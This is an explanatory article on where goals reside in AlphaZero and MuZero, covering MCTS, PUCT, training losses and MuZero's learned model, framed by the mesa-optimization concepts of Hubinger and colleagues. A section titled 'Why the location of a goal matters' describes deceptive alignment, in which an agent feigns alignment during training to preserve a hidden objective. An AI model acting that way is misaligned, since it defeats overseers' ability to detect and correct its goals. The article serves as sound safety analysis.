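# Hard-coded search and externally fixed objectives in AlphaZero and MuZero

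## The question and the terms it uses

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go; MuZero plays those three and 57 Atari video games. Both combine a trained neural network with a hard-coded search, a look-ahead procedure that programmers wrote and that runs outside the network. This procedure, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position and averages their values. The designers also fixed the objective, which is to win in the board games and to score highly in Atari. The two programs are therefore a useful case for a question in AI safety: when a trained system acts as though it had a goal, which part of the system, if any, contains that goal?

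The question is easy to answer for an older kind of chess program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. It scored a position s with the weighted sum v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw. Here φ(s) is a list of features that people had designed, including material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and the bishop pair, and w is the list of their weights, which were tuned partly by hand and partly automatically. A minimax search, which assumes that each side always picks its best reply, carried the scores from the ends of the lines it examined back to the moves available now. Someone who had never seen the program play could read the search and the scoring rule in the source code and work out which of two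 positions it would rate higher.

A trained network's source code specifies layers of arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on many weights that an automatic procedure adjusted until the outputs scored well. Anyone can print the weights, but none is labelled with an aim, and the network may not have one. Researchers have to infer any aim from what the network does or from a study of its internals. AlphaZero combines a trained network, which replaces handmade features like Stockfish's, with a search that people wrote. The network made the search much more selective. In the 2017 chess matches, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

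### Policy, value and model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that it becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. AlphaZero's environment is a board game that it plays against itself. Under the rules, the final position scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero plays randomly at first, but the results of its games gradually shift its weights towards advantageous moves (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*).

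A policy assigns a probability to each available action. In the opening position of chess, a policy might give 40% to advancing the king's pawn and spread the rest over the other moves. A value is an estimate of the outcome from a given position. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a position from which a player would win 50% of games, draw 30% and lose 20% has a value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. AlphaZero uses a single network that outputs both a policy and a value, and the names policy network and value network refer to those two parts of it.

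In Atari games, points arrive throughout play, so the value is an estimate of the sum of future rewards, u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where each u is a reward and γ is a discount slightly below 1. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, sets γ to 0.997 for Atari. A point that comes a hundred steps later then counts for about 74% of an immediate one.

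In reinforcement learning, a model predicts the next state of the environment and the reward that will follow from an action. Model-based reinforcement learning uses such a model to plan. The rules of chess are a perfect model, and AlphaZero has them built in, while MuZero has to learn its own model. A model-free agent has no explicit model of its environment and no hard-coded planner, and it estimates directly from experience which action is best. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a model-free agent might take the screen as input and estimate how many points each joystick direction will eventually bring. A model-based agent predicts what would follow from each direction and from the moves after that, and compares the consequences.

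Before MuZero, model-free systems such as DQN, R2D2 and Agent57 held the best results on Atari, according to *MuZero*, DeepMind's later account for general readers (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020). In chess and Go, the model-free methods of 2019 were far behind programs that searched. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 Atari games. The 2019 paper also contains a more direct comparison. The researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning (a model-free method that learns the expected return of each action) and removed the search. On Ms. Pac-Man, with the same network size and amount of training, this version reached the same final score as R2D2, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and ended much lower. The researchers conjectured that search supplies a stronger training signal. The experiment covers only one game, but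 it isolates the training method better than comparing separately built agents could.

The label "model-free" describes what the programmers built, not what the network learns. A large enough network could in principle learn to predict and compare possible futures within its weights.

### Optimizers and their objectives

Talk of goals in machines can easily become vague. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) offers a more precise term. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The 2016 version of Stockfish qualifies because it searched over moves and its scoring function was written in its code. A neural network's training procedure also qualifies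 because it searches over possible weights for those that do well on a loss function.

Whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone cannot establish that it is one. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. According to Hubinger and colleagues, most image classifiers are not optimizers either, because although training optimized them for accuracy, they do not optimize anything themselves.

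Whether AlphaZero counts as an optimizer depends largely on where one draws the boundary of "the system". AlphaZero as a whole is an optimizer by design, because its programmers put a tree search into it. The network on its own may or may not be one. The paper concedes that its definition has weaknesses. No general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed when it was written, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one. The paper also assumes that internal search brings a coherent objective with it, while granting that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such an objective.

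When one optimizer produces another, each has an objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to select the network's weights the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta", meaning one level below), and the objective it optimizes for is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, not to a smaller agent inside it. Programmers write the base objective or train a model to supply it, but they don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training.

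Training chooses weights θ to maximize E[O_base(π_θ)], the expected score of the policy π_θ on the base objective. If the mesa-optimizer plans perfectly, π_θ is the policy that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)]. The mesa-objective appears only in the second expression, so training acts on it indirectly, through the behaviour it produces. Any two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour during training receive the same score.

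In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected return, the total reward an agent can expect to collect. AlphaZero differs slightly, because training adjusts the network's weights to bring its value output close to the game result and its policy output close to the move probabilities from the search. The network is thus trained to predict accurately, while the search picks moves that lead to wins.

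A maze shows how the objectives can come apart. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise; that is the base objective. In every training maze the doors happen to be red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and an agent that searches for routes to red things will then behave identically and earn identical rewards. Now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to the blue door, in which case its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective in the new setting too, and the paper calls it robustly aligned. Or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. This agent is pseudo-aligned: it kept its competence in the new maze, and its objective was never the one the programmers had in mind. (It may also fail at both and wander about.)

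A system's behavioral objective is the objective that its behaviour appears to optimize. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, the reconstruction of a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover. Every system has one, even a bottle cap, although the cap's amounts to "do what a bottle cap does", which explains nothing. In the training mazes, an observer could equally well write down "reach doors" or "reach red things". A network might also get through those mazes without comparing any routes, through a stored habit of turning towards red patches. It would then have a behavioral objective but no mesa-objective. Most disputes about whether some network "has a goal" are about this difference, and watching the network play cannot resolve them, at least while it stays in familiar positions.

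More training data would not necessarily help. In another example from the paper, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light from the lamp press the button equally often. The delay before the reward indicates that the reward depends on the lamp, but a procedure that selects agents only by their output cannot use this information.

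### Why the location of a goal matters

An agent that runs to red objects is a nuisance, but its error shows as soon as someone tries a blue door. Scheming is a more serious worry. A scheming agent behaves well in training to protect a goal its trainers would otherwise remove. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a three-by-three grid, where the base objective is to reach corner A and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs. Training can modify the agent after each of the first two, and if the agent visits B in either of them, training replaces its objective with the base objective. An agent that goes to B in the first run therefore gets there only once. An agent that goes to A in the first two runs keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. If the agent knows all this, going to A first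 better serves its mesa-objective, and it looks perfectly aligned to its trainers until training ends.

The paper gives three conditions for such behaviour. The mesa-optimizer's objective must extend across updates of its weights, so that it covers what later versions of the mesa-optimizer do. The mesa-optimizer must be able to model that training selects it for a base objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. All three conditions presuppose a learned objective that differs from the base objective. An agent has no reason to defect later if it has no objective of its own to protect, or if its objective robustly matches the base objective.

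A network can also know the base objective without pursuing it. Training may make the network pursue the base objective, or the network may only represent it as a fact about its surroundings, as the agent in the grid represents the importance of corner A. Finding a representation of "winning" in a network would not show which is true. This problem hardly arises in a program like Stockfish, because the objective is in code that everyone can read and training cannot rewrite. If AlphaZero's goal is in a comparable place, its network could lack one of the ingredients of scheming.

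### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The line of programs began with AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes separate policy and value networks, which learned from human expert games and from self-play. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It used no human games, had one network instead of two, and did without rollouts, the fast random games that other Go programs used to estimate who would win. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In December 2017 AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, with the rules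 of each game as its only built-in knowledge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes it as the first program to be both general and strong. In the fuller evaluation of December 2018, it played 1,000 games against the 2016 Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six. MuZero, in November 2019, replaced the rules in its search with a learned model. DeepMind had by then removed the human games, the handmade features and the built-in rules, but each program kept a hard-coded tree search and a measure of success that came from outside the network.

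### Two claims to test

People defined winning for AlphaZero and MuZero and wrote the search that looks for winning moves, while the network supplied suggestions and estimates. This suggests that the goal was outside the network. But most of the numbers the search uses come from the network, so it is hard to establish what the search actually maximizes. The main evidence here is the source code and the training equations.

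A bolder claim is that this arrangement made the network less likely to learn a goal of its own. Because the program already had a strong search, learning another one in the weights would have improved performance less. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019 for hard-coded optimization in general. Testing it requires evidence from inside trained networks and comparisons with agents that had no built-in search, because source code doesn't show what a network has learned. The bolder claim could be false even if the modest one is true, since a program can have an explicit official goal and still contain a network that has learned to look ahead by itself.

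## How AlphaZero's search picks a move and where the game result enters

AlphaZero's search keeps a tree of positions in memory. The root is the current position, and each legal move leads to the position that would follow. For every move a from a position s, the program stores four numbers:

- N(s, a), the number of simulations that have passed through the move
- W(s, a), the sum of the values that those simulations brought back
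- Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a), the average of those values
- P(s, a), the prior probability that the policy network gave the move

Each simulation starts at the root, follows moves down to a position not yet in the tree, and carries one new value back up. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. AlphaGo Zero, whose search is nearly the same, ran 1,600 per move in about 0.4 seconds (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

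### One simulation

On the way down, the search has to choose a move at every position it passes through. It takes the move with the highest score under the PUCT rule, which adds a bonus for exploration to the move's average so far:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to all the moves from s, and C(s) scales the bonus. Each visit to a move increases the denominator and so shrinks that move's bonus, while visits to other moves increase √N(s) and slowly raise it. The prior multiplies the whole bonus, so the search takes far longer to try a move with a prior of 0.01 than one with a prior of 0.5. The priors largely decide where the simulations go early in a search, and the averages largely decide later.

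AlphaGo Zero used a constant for C. In the final version of AlphaZero, C(s) = 1.25 + ln((1 + N(s) + 19,652) / 19,652), which rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 visits. A member of the AlphaZero project also posted the constants 1.25 and 19,652 in *Alphazero news*, a thread on a computer-chess forum. Straka (2024) points out in the lecture slides *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero* that DeepMind published no experiments supporting these values and never explained why it changed the standard exploration formula.

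When the simulation arrives at a new position, the program adds it to the tree and runs the network on it once. The network returns a list of move probabilities p and a value v. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero, rescales the rest and stores them as the priors of the new position's moves, whose visit counts start at zero. Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero does without rollouts, so an ordinary simulation ends with the network's estimate v and no game result is involved. The exception is a new position in which the game is over. At such a terminal node the program ignores the network and takes the score from its simulator, the code that implements the rules. (MuZero has no simulator inside its tree and uses the network's value there too.)

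The program then carries the value back to the root. For every move along the path, it adds 1 to the visit count and adds the value to the move's total, with the sign set by whose turn it was. A position worth +0.4 to White is worth −0.4 to Black, so each move is scored from the point of view of the side making it. The search can therefore maximize at every turn and still represent an opponent who is trying to win.

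### From visit counts to a move

After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(root, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(root, b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the choice favours the move with the most visits. Suppose two moves have 600 and 200 visits. With τ = 1, the program plays them with probabilities of 75% and 25%. With τ = 0.5, it squares the counts first, and the probabilities become 90% and 10%. As τ approaches zero, the probability of playing the most-visited move approaches 100%.

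AlphaZero needs randomness in training because it would otherwise keep playing the same game. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it chose moves at random, in proportion to their visit counts, throughout its training games. The pseudocode DeepMind released a year later does this only for the first 30 half-moves (15 by each side), according to Lc0 (2018), the project behind an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. In training, the program also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that moves with low priors still have some chance of a visit. In matches, it generally plays the most visited move, then keeps the part of the tree below that move for the next search and discards the rest.

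### A mate behind an unpromising move

Suppose a player has two legal moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B 0.2. The value network estimates the position after A at +0.3 and the position after B at −0.1, from the point of view of the player choosing between them. But B leaves the opponent only one legal reply, after which the player can give mate.

Some assumptions simplify the arithmetic. Every position below A evaluates to +0.3, the position after the forced reply evaluates to −0.1, and the network puts nearly all its probability on the mating move once that move is available. There is no noise at the root, and C stays constant instead of growing slightly. According to Lc0's reading of the pseudocode, AlphaZero's search code uses values from 0 to 1, so the constant 1.25 becomes 2.5 on the −1 to +1 scale used here, and a move with no visits counts as lost, so its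 Q is −1.

In the first simulation A and B tie, and we can let A have it. A then keeps winning the comparison for some time, because B starts from −1 and has a small prior. After 14 simulations, all of them through A, the scores are:

- A: 0.3 + 2.5 · 0.8 · √14 / 15 = 0.80
- B: −1 + 2.5 · 0.2 · √14 / 1 = 0.87

Simulation 15 therefore goes to B, and the network returns −0.1. That is much better than the assumed loss, so simulation 16 goes through B as well and adds the position after the forced reply. B's bonus has now shrunk to a third of what it would be without visits, and the next nine simulations go to A. After 25 simulations, the scores are:

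- A: 0.3 + 2.5 · 0.8 · √25 / 24 = 0.717
- B: −0.1 + 2.5 · 0.2 · √25 / 3 = 0.733

Simulation 26 goes down B for the third time, passes the forced reply and reaches the mate. The simulator scores it +1, the first game result to enter the tree in this search. B's average rises from −0.1 to (−0.1 − 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.27. Every further simulation through B ends at the same mate and adds another +1.

| After simulation | Visits to A | Visits to B | Average of A | Average of B |
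|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 0.30 | none (counts as −1) |
| 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 25 | 23 | 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 26 (mate found) | 23 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 27 | 23 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 47 | 23 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 79 | 23 | 56 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 800 | about 80 | about 720 | 0.30 | almost 1 |

B has the higher average from simulation 27 onwards but doesn't lead in visits until simulation 47. If the search stopped at simulation 40, the program would play A and miss a forced mate that was already in its tree. With the full 800 simulations, B gets about 90% of the visits. A still gets an occasional simulation because its exploration bonus grows while the search explores other moves.

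A minimax search such as Stockfish's would have scored B as a win as soon as it found the forced mate, whatever its earlier estimates were. AlphaZero averages its estimates, so the two early values of −0.1 stay in B's total and only gradually lose their weight. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network, whose estimates contain occasional large errors. Averaging tends to cancel those errors out, while minimax carries the largest of them up to the root. However, averaging is somewhat slow to respond in positions like this one, where a single line decides the result.

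The example also depends on the network giving the mating move a high enough prior once it is one move away. Suppose the prior were only 0.01 and the network rated the alternatives at −0.1. The unvisited mating move would start at −1, so its bonus would have to make up at least 0.9. The bonus term 2.5 · 0.01 · √N(s) doesn't reach 0.9 until N(s) is 1,296, so a search of 800 simulations would never try the mate, and the simulator's correct score for it would never enter the search.

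*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the search with a position from a game against Stockfish in which AlphaZero played White. It shows the ten most visited positions in the tree at stages from 100 simulations to a million. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6, and AlphaZero eventually pushed one to d5.

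### Training on the output of the search

In its training games, AlphaZero runs a search for every move and stores the position s, the search probabilities π, and the game's result z from the point of view of the player to move. The result is available only after the game ends, when the program assigns it to every position, with the sign switched where the loser is to move. A strong move by the losing side therefore still gets z = −1, and it takes many games for this noise to average out.

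Training adjusts the weights θ by gradient descent to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the value network's estimate and the game result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities and the policy network's probabilities, which is smallest when p equals π. The third penalizes large weights to limit overfitting, and AlphaGo Zero set its coefficient c to 0.0001.

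In the mate example, the search turned priors of 0.8 and 0.2 into probabilities of about 0.1 and 0.9. With the old priors, the cross-entropy is −(0.1 · ln 0.8 + 0.9 · ln 0.2), or about 1.47. If the network learned to output 0.1 and 0.9, the cross-entropy would fall to about 0.33, the minimum for that target. The player also wins the game, so z = +1. A value estimate of 0.3 for the position would contribute (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to the loss, and training would push that estimate up.

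This is distillation, in which the policy network learns to output in one pass the result of an 800-simulation search. Silver and colleagues describe it in the AlphaGo Zero paper as projecting the stronger policy of the search back into the network. The next search of the same position then starts from better priors. If the priors had moved all the way to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, PUCT would reach the mate by the fourth simulation instead of the twenty-sixth, even with the value estimates unchanged. The search can use the saved simulations to look further ahead, which produces better targets for the next round of training. Straka describes the end point of this process as a fixed point, a network whose output the search no longer changes.

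The policy term contains π but not z. Nobody tells the policy network which moves won games. It learns which moves the search visited most, and the game result influences it only through the numbers that guided those visits. (The separation is not perfect, because the policy and value outputs share most of the network's weights, so the value term also shapes the features that the policy output relies on.)

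In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues report that the chess training run used 44 million games and 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each. The run took nine hours on thousands of specialized processors. Each step drew its positions from the most recent million games, so old games by weaker versions gradually dropped out.

### Where the game result enters

In AlphaZero, the result of a game enters the calculation in two places, under the same scoring rule. During search, the simulator scores terminal nodes, and these scores affect which move that search chooses. During training, the result of each finished game becomes the value target z, which changes the network's weights and therefore the estimates in all later searches.

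In an opening position, 800 simulations are unlikely to reach the end of a game, so game results influence the search only through the value target used to train the network. Near the end, many simulations may reach terminal nodes, and the simulator's scores can then override a bad estimate, as they did in the mate example.

AlphaGo Zero used game results in two more ways. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest weights. The designers also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically to win more games. AlphaZero mostly reused these settings without retuning them for each type of game.

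Training occasionally uses a substitute for a game's real result. Chess and shogi games that exceed a maximum length, 512 moves in the posted settings, count as draws regardless of the position. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero also resigned games that its search evaluated as lost, so its own estimate determined the winner of those games. To limit mistaken resignations, the designers had it play 10% of games to the end and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would give up a game it could have won.

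| Part of AlphaZero | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Legal moves, resulting positions, end of the game | Code |
| Score of a finished game (−1, 0 or +1) | Code |
| PUCT rule, averaging, choice by visit count | Code |
| Loss function | Code |
| Prior probabilities P(s, a) | Learned |
| Value estimate v | Learned |
| Average value Q(s, a) | Code, applied to learned estimates and terminal scores |
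| Search probabilities π | Code, applied to all of the above |

The code contains both the instruction to prefer higher values and the definition of a win. Q(s, a), the quantity the search compares, is a mixture of the network's estimates and the simulator's scores. In the mate example, A's average consisted entirely of network estimates, while B's came to consist almost entirely of simulator scores.

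### Why the margin of victory doesn't count

In Go, the player with more territory wins, and the margin can be half a point or a hundred. AlphaGo Zero's simulator counts the points to determine the winner but returns only +1 or −1. The value target is the same number, so the margin never reaches the search tree or the training loss.

Suppose a Go program must choose between a safe move and an ambitious one. The safe move wins by one point 95% of the time and loses by one point otherwise. The ambitious move wins by 30 points 80% of the time and loses by 30 otherwise. A program that maximized its expected margin would play the ambitious move, which gains 18 points on average compared with 0.9 for the safe one. AlphaZero instead scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so the safe move is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and the ambitious move 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If its estimates are accurate, it plays the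 safe move and gives up the chance of a large win. To a spectator counting points, this can look like weak play in a position that is already won. To make the program play for large wins, the designers would have to change the win/loss scoring in both places where it enters.

The AlphaGo Zero paper includes a self-play game from the 70th hour of training that White won by half a point. This is weak evidence of indifference to the margin of victory, because close games are also expected when a program plays an equally strong copy of itself. AlphaZero's chess games are stronger evidence, because in several of its wins against Stockfish it sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage. Stockfish's scoring function had explicit terms for material, while in AlphaZero a piece matters only as far as it changes the expected result.

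Under this scoring, a win has the same value however long it takes. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that AlphaZero's rewards come at the end of the game and without a discount, so a mate in three and a mate in thirty are both worth +1. AlphaZero also accounts for draws by estimating the expected result, so a certain draw is worth 0, the same as equal chances of winning and losing. AlphaGo Zero estimated only the probability of winning, which was enough because its Go games had no draws.

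A program scored by a fixed rule at the end of each game may still not play as if it is trying to win. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. Its code did not reward captures, and the scoring rule did not change during training. Someone who saw only those early games might well have concluded that the program's goal was to capture stones.

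## What MuZero learns for itself and what stays fixed

In AlphaZero's search, the simulator computes the position after each move and scores the games that end inside the tree. MuZero keeps the search almost unchanged but removes the simulator, so the network has to do both jobs. Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted a method that would also work where no perfect simulator is available, as in robotics. Their Atari agent sees only the screen and its own past actions, and has to learn from experience what those actions do.

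### The three functions of the network

MuZero's network has three parts, and training adjusts them together:

- The representation function h converts recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current position: s₀ = h(observations).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
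- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ). It does the work of AlphaZero's policy and value networks.

At the start of a search, the program runs h once to get the hidden state at the root. Each simulation then goes down the tree under the PUCT rule until it tries a move for the first time. The program calls g to get the hidden state after that move and f to evaluate it, and carries the value back up. In Atari, where points arrive during play, it also adds the rewards that g predicted along the way. A simulation that goes l moves deep sends this estimate back to the root:

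G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(l−1) · r_l + γ^l · v_l

The network outputs every r and v in this sum. Board games have no rewards before the end, so only the value v_l remains.

Atari games score points on very different scales: MuZero scored 21 in Pong and nearly a million in Seaquest. This makes it hard to balance values against the exploration bonus in the same way for every game. MuZero therefore rescales the average values in its search tree to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest it has found so far, so programmers don't have to supply a maximum score for each game.

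MuZero's hidden state only has to support correct predictions of rewards, values and moves, so it need not resemble a board or a screen. In theoretical work, this is called value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if, for every combination of them, it predicts the same rewards plus later value as the real environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such a model can be right about value while it is wrong about what the agent would observe. For example, a model of Breakout could lose track of the score display and still qualify if it predicted the points correctly. The more policies and value functions the set contains, the fewer models qualify, until only the true environment is left. A model could therefore work well for the moves MuZero usually plays and badly for others.

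### Training on five moves at a time

For each training example, the program picks a position from a stored game, along with the next five moves that MuZero actually played. It runs h on the observations up to that position and then applies g five times, once for each move, without giving the network any of the later observations. This produces six hidden states, counting the first, and f outputs a policy and a value for each of them. The loss compares these predictions with what happened in the game:

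l = Σₖ₌₀…₅ [ L_value(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + L_policy(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + Σₖ₌₁…₅ L_reward(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + c‖θ‖²

Here zₜ₊ₖ is the value target k moves later, πₜ₊ₖ is the set of probabilities that the search produced there, and uₜ₊ₖ is the reward from the environment. The loss has no term comparing an imagined hidden state with the one h would produce from the real position. An error in the dynamics function increases the loss only if it makes a prediction of reward, value or policy worse.

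In board games the value target is the final result, as in AlphaZero, and the researchers dropped the reward term. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so there the target combines ten real rewards with an estimate of everything after them:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

The last term, νₜ₊₁₀, is the average value at the root of the search that the program ran ten steps later. Suppose the agent scores 10 points on the third step and nothing else, and the later search estimates 200 further points. With γ = 0.997, the target is 9.9 + 194.1 = 204, and about 95% of it is MuZero's own estimate. That estimate still depends on real points, because it has its own training target that includes the ten rewards after it, and so on through the game. But the target depends less directly on the score than in chess, where the target is the game's result.

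### The rules that dropped out of the search

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to find the position after each move, list the legal moves, and detect when a game is over. MuZero's search does not use the rules, except that it can query the environment for the legal moves at the root.

The dynamics function replaces the rules for how moves change the position, and in Go it does this very well. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave trained AlphaZero and MuZero programs increasing amounts of time per move, up to ten seconds, a hundred times longer than the searches in training. MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero at every time limit, although AlphaZero had a perfect simulator.

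MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, not at every node as AlphaZero does. Below the root, the search can try illegal moves but rarely does, because they never occur in the training games and the policy network soon learns to give them very low probabilities.

The change that matters most for where the goal is located is at terminal nodes. AlphaZero's search uses the simulator's score there, but MuZero's uses the network's value, as it does at every other node. In the mate example above, the simulator's +1 corrected the network's low estimate of move B. MuZero's search would instead use the network's value for the mated position. If that value were 0.97, MuZero would still find the mate. If it were −0.1, B's average would stay at −0.1 however many simulations went through it, and MuZero would play the other move even though its search tree contained the checkmate.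 The true result of a game can therefore affect MuZero's search only through training, where it is a target used to update the network's weights.

Later papers also describe MuZero's search as relying on the network's value estimates. *TransZero* (2025), which uses a transformer network to expand MuZero's tree in parallel, explains that the value estimate stands in for the long-term return because playing every line to its end is infeasible in complex environments. *OptionZero* (2025), which adds options (learned sequences of actions) to the search, describes the value passed back up the tree as the network's.

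MuZero's search has no signal that a game is over, so it can also continue past the end. During training, the program treats a finished game as a state that no further move can change, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined how well this works in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero with a decoder, an additional network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. In one search tree from Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the search continued after Black had won and White also completed a row of five, but the value estimate still favoured Black. They then continued each of 500 games for 100 imagined moves after its end, and the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten of those moves. These impossible continuations are most common near the end of a game and in large trees, so the network's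 training covers most of what an ordinary search needs.

### What the search contributes

Because MuZero's scoring inside the tree is now learned, the hard-coded part of its search amounts to a procedure for comparing the network's outputs. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how much this procedure contributes, and at which stage, in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Full MuZero uses the search to produce policy targets and to choose moves in both training games and tests. The researchers built variants in which a one-step look-ahead replaced the full search for producing targets, or the policy network chose moves without any search.

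They ran ten copies of each variant on each of eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero; Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman with varying mazes; the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban; Go on a 9×9 board; and the simulated control tasks Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Variant | Policy targets | Moves in training | Moves in tests | Median score |
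|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step look-ahead | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step look-ahead | Full search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, which provided better targets and steered the agent into more useful experience. The two effects were roughly additive. After training, the policy network could play without search and keep about nine tenths of the full score. In a separate evaluation of finished agents, excluding Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points.

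Go and Acrobot were large exceptions to the median. In Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but only 40% when the policy network chose the moves without search. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing a double pendulum upright, the score fell from 620 to 203. Removing search at test time made no difference in Hero.

Looking far ahead mattered less than one might expect. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two moves during training, the policy network still reached reasonable strength, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in those two games but worsened performance in Minipacman. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments don't require much look-ahead, which is a reason not to treat the small average gain as a general fact about search. Schrittwieser and colleagues had also found in 2019 that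 longer searches improved MuZero's Go considerably, while its average Atari score stopped rising at about 100 simulations.

### Why the search keeps to familiar moves

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS in trained agents with breadth-first search, which tries every move at one depth before it goes deeper. Their version ignored the policy network's priors, carried the highest value up the tree instead of the average, and played the move with the highest value. Sokoban has five possible actions, so after five simulations this search has evaluated each action once and picks the one with the highest value. It performed far worse than the policy network did without any search, and the same happened in other tasks.

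A faulty dynamics function cannot explain this, because performance also collapsed when the researchers replaced the learned model with the real simulator. The value network was then the only learned component in the search. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that its errors are larger for moves to which the policy network assigns low probability. MuZero seldom plays those moves, so it has little training data on what follows them. A search that tries every move and plays the one with the highest estimated value is therefore likely to choose a move whose value is greatly overestimated. MCTS runs few simulations on the unlikely moves because their priors are low.

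The learned model has a similar weakness. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the environment gave. Predictions for short sequences were almost perfect, but the errors grew with length, even when the agent chose the actions itself. They also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards.

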